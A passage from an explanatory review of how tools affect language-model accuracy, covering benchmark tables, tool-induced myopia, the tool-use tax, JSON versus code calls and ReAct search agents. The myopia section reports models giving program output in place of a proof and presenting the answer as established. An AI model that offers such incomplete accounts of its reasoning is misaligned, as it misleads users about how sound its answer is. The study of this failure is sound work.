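Giving the untrained model an interpreter didn't help, and imitation alone made it much worse (48.1%). Reinforcement learning then added 30 points. The table doesn't include a copy of Qwen3-4B that had the same reinforcement learning without an interpreter, so some of the 13-point gain over the base model may come from extra practice at mathematics. ASTER is a better comparison for judging the format, because it has the same base model and similar training. THINC leads ASTER by about 4 points and the 235-billion-parameter model by about 3, but the 95% confidence intervals on these averages extend 4 or 5 points either side. THINC also used fewer tool calls than ASTER, 6.1 per problem against 11.1. All the example solutions were for problems with whole-number answers, which a program can often find by searching, so the format may do less well on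 problems that ask for an argument.

A program had printed the final answer in 99.2% of THINC-4B's attempts, compared with 88.4% for ReTool and 74.3% for rStar2-Agent. So THINC-4B's answers do come from the interpreter, though a program can still compute the wrong thing. Copying errors are also possible. The prompt for Qwen3.5-27B specified that every program would run in a fresh process, so the model had to retype values from earlier outputs into each new program.

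Hwang and colleagues tested whether removing the words between programs made it harder to recover from a crash. When the first three programs all crashed, THINC-4B still got between 64% and 69% of those problems right. ASTER recovered in 52.1% of cases after one crash and in 18.5% after five. These percentages aren't directly comparable because each model crashes on different problems.

### What tools add to the strongest models

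For the strongest models, the usual evidence on tools is a pair of scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very hard questions, some with images. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), every question has a known answer that is easy to check but hard to find with a quick web search. When the exam launched, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

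Developers publish the scores in launch announcements and in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The April figures below are from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of the results in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. R&D World (2026) compiled the June figures from the system cards and OpenAI's launch material, and Vellum reproduced the September figures from Anthropic's launch table. The share of errors removed is calculated from the two scores.

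| Published in 2026 | Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% |
| April | GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 | 20% |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 22% |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| June | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
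| June | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

Within Anthropic's models the gain fell from 13 points to 4, mostly because the models improved so much without tools. From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1, the no-tool score rose by 21 points and the score with tools by 12. The best score with tools has barely moved since April and is still around 65%. That could mean the remaining questions are ones where neither searching nor calculating helps, or that some of the listed answers are wrong, as in GSM8K. (Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. The company announced a successor in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

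The gain in the Mythos Preview test can't be attributed to a calculator or a search engine alone. With tools, the model could search the web, open pages, run code and write programs that called its other tools. The harness also compressed the context every 50,000 tokens, so the model could keep working for up to 3 million tokens. The score with tools therefore combines the effects of looking up facts, calculating exactly and working for longer. More computation can raise scores without any tool, as majority voting does. Separating these effects would take at least three more runs, with search only, with code only, and with no tools but the same token allowance.

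Search probably accounts for most of the gain, which would fit TIDE-Bench's results on factual questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also lists the exam under agentic search rather than reasoning.

A model that can search may also find the exam's answers, because people discuss the questions online. Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss them. For Mythos Preview, it also had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript and flag answers that seemed to come from such a site, and it counted confirmed cases as wrong. The score can be too high if the blocklist misses a site. Marking a question wrong can make the score too low, because the model might have solved it without the leak.

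Scores from different developers are even harder to compare. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, but each company uses its own harness and settings. The same article describes a score on another test that rose from 63 to 99 when only the adapter between model and test changed. Safeguards can also affect scores. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and without tools Fable 5 scored 57.8%, about a point lower than Mythos 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports an independent test in which Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%.

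### Tool-induced myopia

The final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it is sound. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) compares the written solutions of models with and without a code interpreter. It defines tool-induced myopia as a model narrowing its reasoning to what its tool can compute and offering the output in place of an argument. Using code for a difficult calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also supplies the derivation.

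In one of their examples, the task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini-2.5-Flash finds the set 6 to 11 by algebra. It then runs a Python search, which also finds 1 to 6 and 2 to 7, and writes that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

The answer is right, but there are infinitely many sets and the program tried only some of them. The missing step is short. If the smallest number is $n$, the largest product available is $(n+4)(n+5)$, and the smallest possible sum of the other two products is $n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2)$. The product can only be as large as the sum if

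$$n^2 - 3n - 18 \le 0,$$

which means that $n$ is at most 6. With that one line, checking six cases by computer would be a complete proof.

#### How the study worked

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not enough. GPT-5 did the sorting, and two of the researchers labelled 40 random questions to check it. Both agreed with 76.2% of the problems that GPT-5 had placed in this category, so perhaps a quarter of the collection doesn't quite belong there. They tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems and kept the rest for training. They used four measures:

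- Accuracy is the share of problems with the right final answer.
- For the win rate, GPT-5 reads a model's solutions with and without tools in random order and picks the one with fewer errors of logic, assumption, strategy and algebra.
- The miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that GPT-5 can't find in the model's solution.
- The step score comes from a small model, trained on about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematical reasoning, that rates whether each step is correct.

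The last three cover only problems where the final answer was right. Each pair in the table gives the result without tools, then with them.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Miss rate (%) | Step score (%) | Tool solution preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 | 50.9 |
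| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 | 44.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 | 47.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 | 47.6 |

On average, the interpreter raised accuracy by 5.5 points while the other three measures got slightly worse. GPT-5 also classified the errors in the solutions. With tools, arithmetic and algebra errors became less common, while errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common in nearly every model. For most models, the gap widened as the number of tool calls in a solution grew.

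#### How far the results support the claim

Two of the seven models account for over four fifths of the total accuracy gain. o4-mini gained 19.3 points and Claude Opus 4 gained 12.5, while the other five gained 1.3 on average. o4-mini and Opus 4 are also the only two whose tool solutions GPT-5 preferred. The models that gained most from the interpreter therefore didn't write worse arguments by this measure, although their miss rates and step scores did get worse. GPT-5 fits the description of myopia best, because it gained 4.4 points of accuracy but its solutions became less convincing. The paper's abstract reports that models without tools win up to 41.5% more often, but this figure comes from the ratio of 58.6 to 41.4 for GPT-4.1-mini, which lost accuracy with the interpreter.

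Several of the preferences are also close to 50%. GPT-4.1 solved 246 of the problems without tools, so at most 246 pairs can contain two correct solutions. With that many comparisons, chance alone typically shifts a 50% result by about 3 points, so GPT-4.1's 45.6% isn't clearly different from 50%.

GPT-5 chose the problems, judged the solutions and was one of the seven models under test. The random order removes one known bias, but GPT-5 may still favour a page of derivation over a program and its output because the derivation looks more thorough. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that the miss rate can penalise valid alternatives, since a proof by induction may share no steps with a reference proof that counts cases. Correct solutions written without any tool already lacked 46.2% of the reference steps, and the interpreter added only 2.6 points. The step score is the least convincing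 of the four measures, since GPT-4.1-mini scores far above GPT-5 on it, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems.

All of these measures are also based only on the solution that a model writes for the user. o4-mini and GPT-5 first reason in text that OpenAI doesn't release, so a gap in the written solution may come from a gap in the reasoning or just from a terse write-up.

Another plausible explanation for the link between more tool calls and weaker arguments is that harder problems lead to both. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model, and had the highest share of preferred tool solutions.

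Human review provides firmer evidence that myopia exists. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues took the ten most suspicious correct solutions from each model and found myopia in 38 of 70 (54.3%). Because they picked the worst cases, this rate is a poor guide to how common myopia is overall.

In one problem, a chess piece on a 7 × 7 board moves like a king but can't stay in its column, and the task is to find the most cells it can visit without repeating one. o4-mini derives a bound that is too weak to help, then gives 43 as the result of a sharper count, with a mention of a computer search. The answer is right because every move takes the piece to a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns have only 21 cells, so it can visit at most 22 in the odd ones, or 43 in total. o4-mini's solution doesn't include this argument or anything like it. A proof checker,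 which accepts a proof only if every step follows, would have rejected the solution.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and their accuracy figures are well out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Stronger models may leave fewer gaps in their arguments, but training that rewards only the final answer does not directly reward this.

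#### Repairing it

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The simpler one adds a sentence to each problem telling the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically.

The other is further training with direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of answers to the same question and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The better answers were solutions GPT-4.1 wrote under the extra instruction. To make the worse ones, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite passages of those solutions to rely on the program's output and skip steps. Both versions kept the same numbers and correct answer, so the training could reward only differences in the argument.

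| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Miss rate | Step score | Preferred over ordinary tool version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 24.6% | 48.1% | 88.6% | 54.4% |
| With tools | 27.0% | 49.9% | 85.9% | n/a |
| With tools and the instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 82.9% | 52.7% |
| With tools, after training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 83.3% | 58.2% |

The instruction removed most of the accuracy gain from the interpreter. Training worked better, since it kept the accuracy and produced solutions that GPT-5 preferred, but the 0.6-point rise in accuracy is only six problems and the step score still fell. The rewriting prompt also suggested stock phrases for the worse answers, such as "the computation suggests", so training may have partly taught GPT-4.1 to avoid such phrases rather than to reason more carefully. Human grading of the solutions would help settle this.

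### Costly attempts and needless checks

Every pass through the loop also costs computing time. While a tool runs, the server may discard its stored work on the text so far, and the model then has to process the whole context again. Long outputs make this worse, because each new token takes longer to generate as the context grows. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, combine the two effects in one measure of cost:

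$$\text{cost} = \sum_{i} \left( L_i + \gamma \, L_i \, D_i \right)$$

$L_i$ is the context length at the start of turn $i$, $D_i$ is the number of tokens the model writes in that turn, and $\gamma$ depends on the model and the hardware (0.002 for Qwen3-32B). With that value, writing 500 tokens comes to 20,000 units after a context of 10,000 tokens and 40,000 units after a context of 20,000. In a test on a busy server, this measure correlated closely with actual running time (0.93), while the number of tokens written did not.

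Across five benchmarks of mathematics, factual questions and mixed research tasks, attempts that ended in a wrong answer generally cost more than those that ended in a right one. The difference remained when Su and colleagues compared problems of similar difficulty, but they call it a correlation. A model that is stuck tends to keep searching and rerunning code, so the cost may be a symptom of failure, and cutting off its tools wouldn't necessarily help. More expensive reasoning can also improve accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length was 16.7 points more accurate than the ordinary version at 1.8 times the cost, but on simple factual questions it was 3.4 points less accurate at 4.2 times the cost.

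Su and colleagues found that a common source of waste is confirmatory tool use, where a model works out an answer in words and then calls the interpreter only to check it. The model writes its longest passage before the first call, and every later turn includes that passage. Other waste comes from unfamiliarity with the tool. The Qwen2.5 models tended to lose accuracy on mathematics when given Python, and they often failed to print the result, so the program ran and returned nothing.

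THINC was meant to end confirmatory use, but Hwang and colleagues' own worked example contains plenty of it. The task, from the 2026 AIME, is to count the whole numbers up to 100 that equal $a + b + ab$ for two different positive integers $a$ and $b$. THINC-4B's first program tries all the pairs and prints 70, which is correct. Four more programs then rerun the search with a different loop, split the 70 values into odd and even, count them again from a rearranged formula, and list the 30 numbers that don't qualify.

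Recounting from a different formula can catch a programming slip, but splitting the same list into odd and even numbers can't reveal a misreading of the question. The model's plan already included the identity $a + b + ab + 1 = (a+1)(b+1)$, which brought it close to a solution without any search. A number therefore qualifies if adding 1 to it gives a product of two different integers greater than 1. Of the 100 integers from 2 to 101, that excludes the 26 primes and the four squares of primes (4, 9, 25 and 49), which leaves 70.

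## How the format of a tool call affects errors

PAL's model writes ordinary Python, which is common in its training data. Most tools accept requests only in a format their developer chose, so a model can identify the right request and still fail because it formats the request incorrectly.

### What the model has to write

The developer first has to declare the tool. According to OpenAI, a declaration contains a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which lists the parameters and the kind of value each one takes. Declarations usually come in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values. A simplified one for the weather tool looks like this:

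```json
{"name": "get_weather",
 "description": "Get the current weather for a location",
 "parameters": {"location": "text, e.g. Bogotá, Colombia",
                "units": "celsius or fahrenheit"}}
```

To use the tool, the model writes a second piece of JSON and then stops generating text:

```json
{"name": "get_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius"}}
```

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) explains that the model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments using only the user's request and the tool declarations. The harness then runs the tool and returns the result.

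Suppose the only tool is a calculator, and a GSM8K question asks how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The right call sends the expression 48 + 48/2, and the calculator returns 72. A model can get this wrong in at least four ways:

- It calls the wrong tool, or one that doesn't exist.
- It sends the wrong argument, such as 48 + 48*2, and gets 144 back without any warning.
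- It writes a malformed call, with a missing bracket or a misspelt parameter, and the harness can't run it.
- It stops too early. For example, it sends 48/2, gets 24 back and gives 24 as the answer.

Software can easily catch a malformed tool call, but not a well-formed call with the wrong content. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls fit the declared schema, but if the correct expression is 48 + 48/2, a call with 48 + 48*2 still fits. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists wrong tools and wrong parameters as the most common failures. A schema may specify that a due date is text but not whether the tool expects "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". When Anthropic added a few sample calls to the declarations, accuracy on complicated parameters rose from 72% to 90% in its internal tests.

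Some models learn one format so narrowly that they fail with any other. Su and colleagues found this with Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for web research. Renaming its search tool from "search" to "google_search_tool" broke its calls, as did asking for one query instead of a list. The Qwen2.5 models sometimes wrote Python the way it appeared in their training data instead of in the required format, so the software serving the models couldn't parse the call. Long reasoning before the call can also cause errors, which *Brief Is Better* (2026) attributes to the model drifting out of the required format and inventing functions.

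### The tool-use tax

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured what tool calling costs in *Are Tools All We Need?*, and they call the lost accuracy the tool-use tax. They took 500 GSM8K questions and made five versions of each: the original and four with added sentences that sound relevant but don't help, such as one about somebody else selling clips. The only tool was a calculator. They then ran the same models under four conditions:

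- CoT: the model has no tools and reasons step by step.
- FCStyle: the prompt follows the style of function calling, but there is still no tool.
- NoopTool: the model can call the calculator, but a placeholder replaces whatever the calculator would have returned.
- Full: the calculator works.

Each condition adds one component, so the difference between neighbouring conditions gives the effect of that component:

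$$\text{Acc(Full)} - \text{Acc(CoT)} = \Delta_{\text{cmp}} + \Delta_{\text{frc}} + \Delta_{\text{sty}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{sty}}$ is FCStyle minus CoT, the loss from the prompt style. $\Delta_{\text{frc}}$ is NoopTool minus FCStyle, the loss from going through the calling procedure. $\Delta_{\text{cmp}}$ is Full minus NoopTool, the gain from real calculation. The three always add up to Full minus CoT, because the FCStyle and NoopTool scores cancel out.

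Qwen3-4B scored 85.44% with CoT, 84.84% with FCStyle, 30.64% with NoopTool and 52.08% with Full. The changes in points are therefore

$$+21.44 - 54.20 - 0.60 = -33.36$$

The model lost 55 points in the steps leading up to using the calculator, and the working calculator recovered 21 of them. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models and with HotPotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one passage. Its tools mainly search and read sentences.

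| Task | Model | CoT | FCStyle | NoopTool | Full | Full minus CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 85.4% | 84.8% | 30.6% | 52.1% | −33.4 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | 91.4% | 78.6% | 50.9% | 75.8% | −15.6 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | 86.8% | 48.8% | 76.6% | −14.1 |
| HotPotQA | Qwen3-4B | 74.8% | 70.9% | 56.7% | 72.3% | −2.5 |
| HotPotQA | Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 84.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% | −1.1 |
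| HotPotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.1% | 85.7% | 84.9% | 86.4% | −0.6 |

Chain of thought scored higher in every row, but on HotPotQA the gap was only 0.6 to 2.5 points. One reason may be that arithmetic is sequential, so one bad step ruins the answer, whereas a model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence or memory.

Most of the calculator's gains were also redundant. Qwen3-4B got 673 cases right with the real calculator and wrong with the placeholder, but it also solved 603 of them (89.6%) with chain of thought. That leaves 70 of 2,500 cases where the calculator improved on chain of thought. For Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini, the overlap was 94.0% and 95.4%.

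The most common failure was stopping too early. Qwen3-4B called the calculator only 1.4 times per problem on average, and 58% of its wrong answers came after too few successful calculations. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier, which they call a gate, on cases where the model had failed with tools and succeeded without them. Whenever the model tries to answer, the gate either accepts the answer or sends the model back for another calculation.

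On questions held out from training, the gate raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%. Telling the model to reason in words before its next calculation raised it further, to 74.9%. Together, the two changes closed 76% of Qwen3-4B's gap to chain of thought. They closed only 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini, so chain of thought was still ahead for all three models. The gate sends an answer back if it estimates at least a 5% chance that the model should continue. With such a low threshold, it probably rejects most answers, so much of the gain may come from making the model try again.

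### How much of the tax is due to format

Qwen3-4B's total loss of 33 points is simply the difference between two scores, but it is much less certain how much of that loss comes from format and how much from calculation.

The main problem is that the placeholder calculator returns nothing useful, while the tool prompt tells the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute in its head. A model that follows these instructions can't solve the task, and one that relies on the calculator's output will be misled. $\Delta_{\text{frc}}$ therefore partly measures the accuracy lost by following instructions to use a broken calculator. The model regains that accuracy when the calculator works, which inflates $\Delta_{\text{cmp}}$ by the same amount. A fairer control would let the model ignore the tool, or would return a clear message that the calculator is unavailable.

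The prompts also differ in that the chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to write out its steps first, while the tool prompt asks for the answer first and a brief explanation after it. Wei and colleagues had already found that reasoning placed after the answer doesn't help. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore probably comes from losing the chain of thought, not from writing JSON. The extra 6 points that Qwen3-4B gained from reasoning in words between calculations fit this explanation.

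Zhang and colleagues' own results don't support their view that the tax is a problem that appears when the input contains distractors. On the original questions, which have no distractors, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% with chain of thought and 51.2% with the calculator, a gap of about 40 points. Its average gap on the four versions with distractors was 32 points. The gap was also wider on the original questions for Qwen3-32B (16 points against 15) and GPT-4.1-mini (18 against 13). The distractors mostly lowered accuracy with chain of thought and hardly changed accuracy with the calculator.

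One of the paper's extra tests gives cleaner evidence that using a tool's output is hard. With a calculator modified to always return the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini still got only 82.2% of the questions right, compared with 90.7% with no tool. A model that expects an intermediate result may keep calculating with a number that is already the answer.

The size of the accuracy loss from the tool-call format probably doesn't carry over to current systems. All three models tested are small or from 2025, and a calculator alone helps very little on grade-school problems with small numbers. Frontier models still gain several points from tools on Humanity's Last Exam.

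Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, ran a similar comparison with better tools. They gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B web search, Python and a file reader, and tested them with and without explicit reasoning. These are the scores before and after adding the tools:

| Model | Explicit reasoning | GPQA (expert science questions) | GAIA |
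|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 44.9% → 39.9% | 4.8% → 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 50.0% → 45.5% | 8.5% → 21.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 53.5% → 47.0% | 9.1% → 20.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 61.1% → 60.1% | 11.5% → 23.0% |

Tools lowered the score on GPQA in all four comparisons and at least doubled it on GAIA, where many tasks require looking something up. Żywot and colleagues think that indiscriminate searching led the models to override correct knowledge. The drops on GPQA are small, but they show that the loss in accuracy from using tools isn't limited to calculators or to one prompt.

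Models can't do some tasks at all without code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* reports 2026 experiments on one such task, a long symbolic one, in which Qwen3 models could run code up to step 31 but not after. At step 32 they got between 0% and 0.4% right, no better than guessing, even though the whole history was still in their context and they had several attempts. On a task like this, code would be worth using even if the tool-call format caused many errors.

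### Writing calls as code

A model can also write its tool calls as a program. CodeAct, an agent from 2024, replaced JSON calls with Python that the harness ran. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeAct raised success on tasks with several tools by up to 20% and needed 30% fewer turns. The gains were largest where calls ran in parallel or built on each other.

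AI companies now sell tool calling through code as a feature. Anthropic introduced programmatic tool calling in November 2025 and illustrates it with the task of finding which members of a team exceeded their travel budget. With JSON calls, the model looks up the 20 members, requests each one's expenses, and has to add up more than 2,000 expense items in its context. With code, it writes one script that fetches the data, does the sums, and prints the two or three people who overspent. As in PAL, the model writes a program and an interpreter does the arithmetic, but here the program can also call tools.

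Programmatic calling cut Anthropic's average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose less, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal retrieval test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. Anthropic later applied the same idea to web search, letting code filter the results before the model reads them. *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* reports that this improved performance by 11% on average with 24% fewer input tokens.

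OpenAI's GPT-5.6 can write JavaScript that calls tools and passes results from one to the next. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends this when the steps are predictable. It recommends direct calls when each result needs fresh judgment, because results passed within the script never reach the model. The model therefore can't detect, for example, that one employee's expenses came back empty.

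#### The same models with both formats

Patel and colleagues compared the two formats on 309 problems from BFCL, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. They tested 14 models, and 11 did at least as well with code as with JSON. Here are six of them:

| Model | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
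| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |

Averaged over all 14 models, JSON was slightly ahead of code (78.6% against 77.0%), because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini did so badly with code. All three wrote the characters `\n` where a script needed an actual line break, so every script longer than one line crashed. Without these three models, code leads by about 4 points. Patel and colleagues conclude that newer generations handle code better, but GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5-nano, which didn't have the problem. The problem therefore looks specific to particular models rather than to older generations.

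Writing tool calls as code instead of JSON helped some models on chains of calls, where one result feeds into the next. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 80.8% to 96.2% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 80.8% to 94.2%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 88.5% to 73.1%. These figures may overstate the benefit of code, because the functions in the test only echo their arguments. In one task, the model has to find a circle's circumference and use it as the side of a square. With code, the model wrote 2 × π × 7 into its script and Python calculated the result. With JSON, the model apparently had to calculate the number itself, whereas a real tool would have returned it.

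The formats also differ when a task needs many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 issued every required JSON call when a task needed up to 70, but its score fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With a script, it made all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 calls in JSON, so the limit comes from the model, not from JSON.

#### Describing what a tool returns

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested complete tasks with tools that return real data. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting tools to models.) The test has 42 simulated tools for jobs such as billing, calendars and customer support, and a program checks whether the model completed each of 119 tasks. Three open models made their calls in JSON or in code. In some runs, a separate small model chose a shortlist of tools. In others, the model being tested either saw every JSON declaration or wrote code and searched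 for tools itself.

| Model | JSON, all tools | JSON, shortlist | Code, shortlist | Code, own search | Code, own search, returns not described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 82.4% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 86.6% | 93.3% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 56.3% | 67.2% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

The two shortlist columns are the fairest comparison of formats because both start from the same kind of list. Code was ahead by 16, 7 and 11 points. However, the 119 tasks come from only 21 templates, and when Rai accounted for this, only Qwen's advantage was statistically clear on a combined score of success, tokens and time.

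The more important results are in the last column, where Rai removed the structure of the returned data from each function's description. Gemma fell by 23 points and Nemotron by 40, leaving both well below their JSON scores, while Qwen hardly changed. A model that uses JSON reads each return before deciding what to do with it, but a model writing a script has to choose which fields to extract before it sees the data. If it guesses that an invoice's field is "total" when it is really "amount", the script fails. In the error budget, code improves $u$ because the program handles the returns exactly, but it can lower $f'$ for a model that has to guess their structure. Anthropic advises developers to document return formats for this reason.

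#### Commands designed for a model

An interface can also help by making mistakes visible. SWE-agent, a 2024 system in which a model fixes bugs in real software projects, replaces the ordinary command line with a few commands designed for a language model. One shows about 100 lines of a file at a time, so that a long file doesn't fill the context. The editing command rejects any change that would break the program's syntax and shows the model the error, so the model can correct an edit that would otherwise have failed silently. In its developers' test on 300 bug reports, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18% with these commands and 11% with an ordinary command line.

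### Offering many tools at once

In an example from Anthropic, the declarations of 58 tools from five common services, such as GitHub and Slack, take up about 55,000 tokens of context before the user asks anything. Longer tool lists also contain more near-duplicates, such as one tool that notifies a user and another that notifies a channel.

Anthropic's remedy is to load tool declarations only when the model searches for them. In its internal tests with large collections of tools, this raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, removing over 40% of the errors in both cases. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at a time.

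*From REST to MCP* (2025) cites earlier work that found losses of 7% to 85% as the number of tools grew. The range seems so wide partly because the kind of tools matters as well as the number. When Patel and colleagues expanded the list to 128 functions by adding ones from unrelated domains, accuracy with JSON calls fell by only 2.3 points on average. Accuracy with code calls rose by 5.5 points, but from a much lower base, and was still about 3 points below JSON. Each condition had only 31 problems, so neither change means much for a single model.

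Models have more trouble choosing between similar tools. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) pooled 370 functions from BFCL, including similar ones such as calc_area_triangle, calculate_triangle_area and calculate_area. They trained a small program to decide how many of the best-matching tools to show for each request, instead of always showing the same number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from lists of varying length and 87.1% of the time from lists of five. When the right tool was on the list but not at the top, the figures were 76.8% and 60.9%. So even five tools can be too many if the wrong one looks like the best match.

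A short list can also leave out the right tool, and then the model can't succeed however well it writes the call. On ToolBench, a benchmark with 3,251 tools, lists of five included the right tool for 64.7% of requests, and lists of varying length included it for 61.9%. Rai found that the small model choosing the shortlists missed a needed tool in 3 of 119 tasks. On a larger set of 238 tasks with code calls, replacing the model's own search with a shortlist raised success from 87.8% to 94.5% for Gemma and from 52.9% to 67.6% for Nemotron. Neither gain was statistically significant on the combined score. Qwen's success rate fell from 99.6% with its own search to 98.3% with the shortlist.

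## Search agents: looking up facts instead of recalling them

An interpreter can work out someone's age from two dates, but it can't supply the dates. A search agent looks them up on the web, searching again if the first results don't answer the question.

### The loop of thought, search and observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022; the name joins "reasoning" and "acting") gave this loop a form that many later agents share. Its prompt contained a few hand-written examples that alternate between a thought in ordinary language, an action, and an observation, which is the text the action returned. Google's PaLM 540B then continued the pattern on a new question. A thought changes nothing outside the context, but it lets the model split up the question, pick out the useful part of the last observation and choose the next search.

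PaLM had three actions. The search action took a name and returned the first five sentences of its Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page didn't exist. The lookup action returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, and the finish action submitted an answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept these tools weak so that the model had to reason about where to look.

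The AutoAgents search agent, which AutoLLM released in May 2023, also combines written reasoning with searches. One of AutoLLM's example questions asks for the average age of the past three presidents when they took office. In May 2023, a clean run could have looked like this:

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I need the last three presidents and the dates they took office. | Search for a list of US presidents | Obama, 20 January 2009; Trump, 20 January 2017; Biden, 20 January 2021 |
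| Now I need their birth dates. | Search for each president in turn | 4 August 1961; 14 June 1946; 20 November 1942 |
| They were 47, 70 and 78, which makes 195 in total. | Finish with 65 | none |

An error can enter at each step:

- The query can be wrong. A search for the average age of presidents at inauguration finds a figure for every president since Washington. The model may also take "past three" to leave out the sitting president, which is a fair reading, and look up Bush (54), Obama and Trump. The average is then 57.
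- The page can be wrong. An article from before 2021 lists Bush, Obama and Trump as the last three presidents, which also leads to 57. A table of ages on election day has Biden at 77, because his birthday fell between the election and the inauguration.
- The subtraction can be wrong. All three men have birthdays after 20 January, so subtracting the years alone makes each of them a year too old, and the average comes out as 66.

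These mistakes lower $f'$, $c$ and $u$ respectively in the error budget. They are all silent failures, because 57 and 66 look as plausible as 65. An interpreter would fix the subtraction only if the program compared full dates. Since January 2025, the model has also had to decide whether to count Trump once or twice.

### What ReAct fixed and what it broke

Yao and colleagues tested PaLM on HotPotQA and on FEVER, where the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. The model received only the question or claim.

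| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Majority vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Searching without written thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
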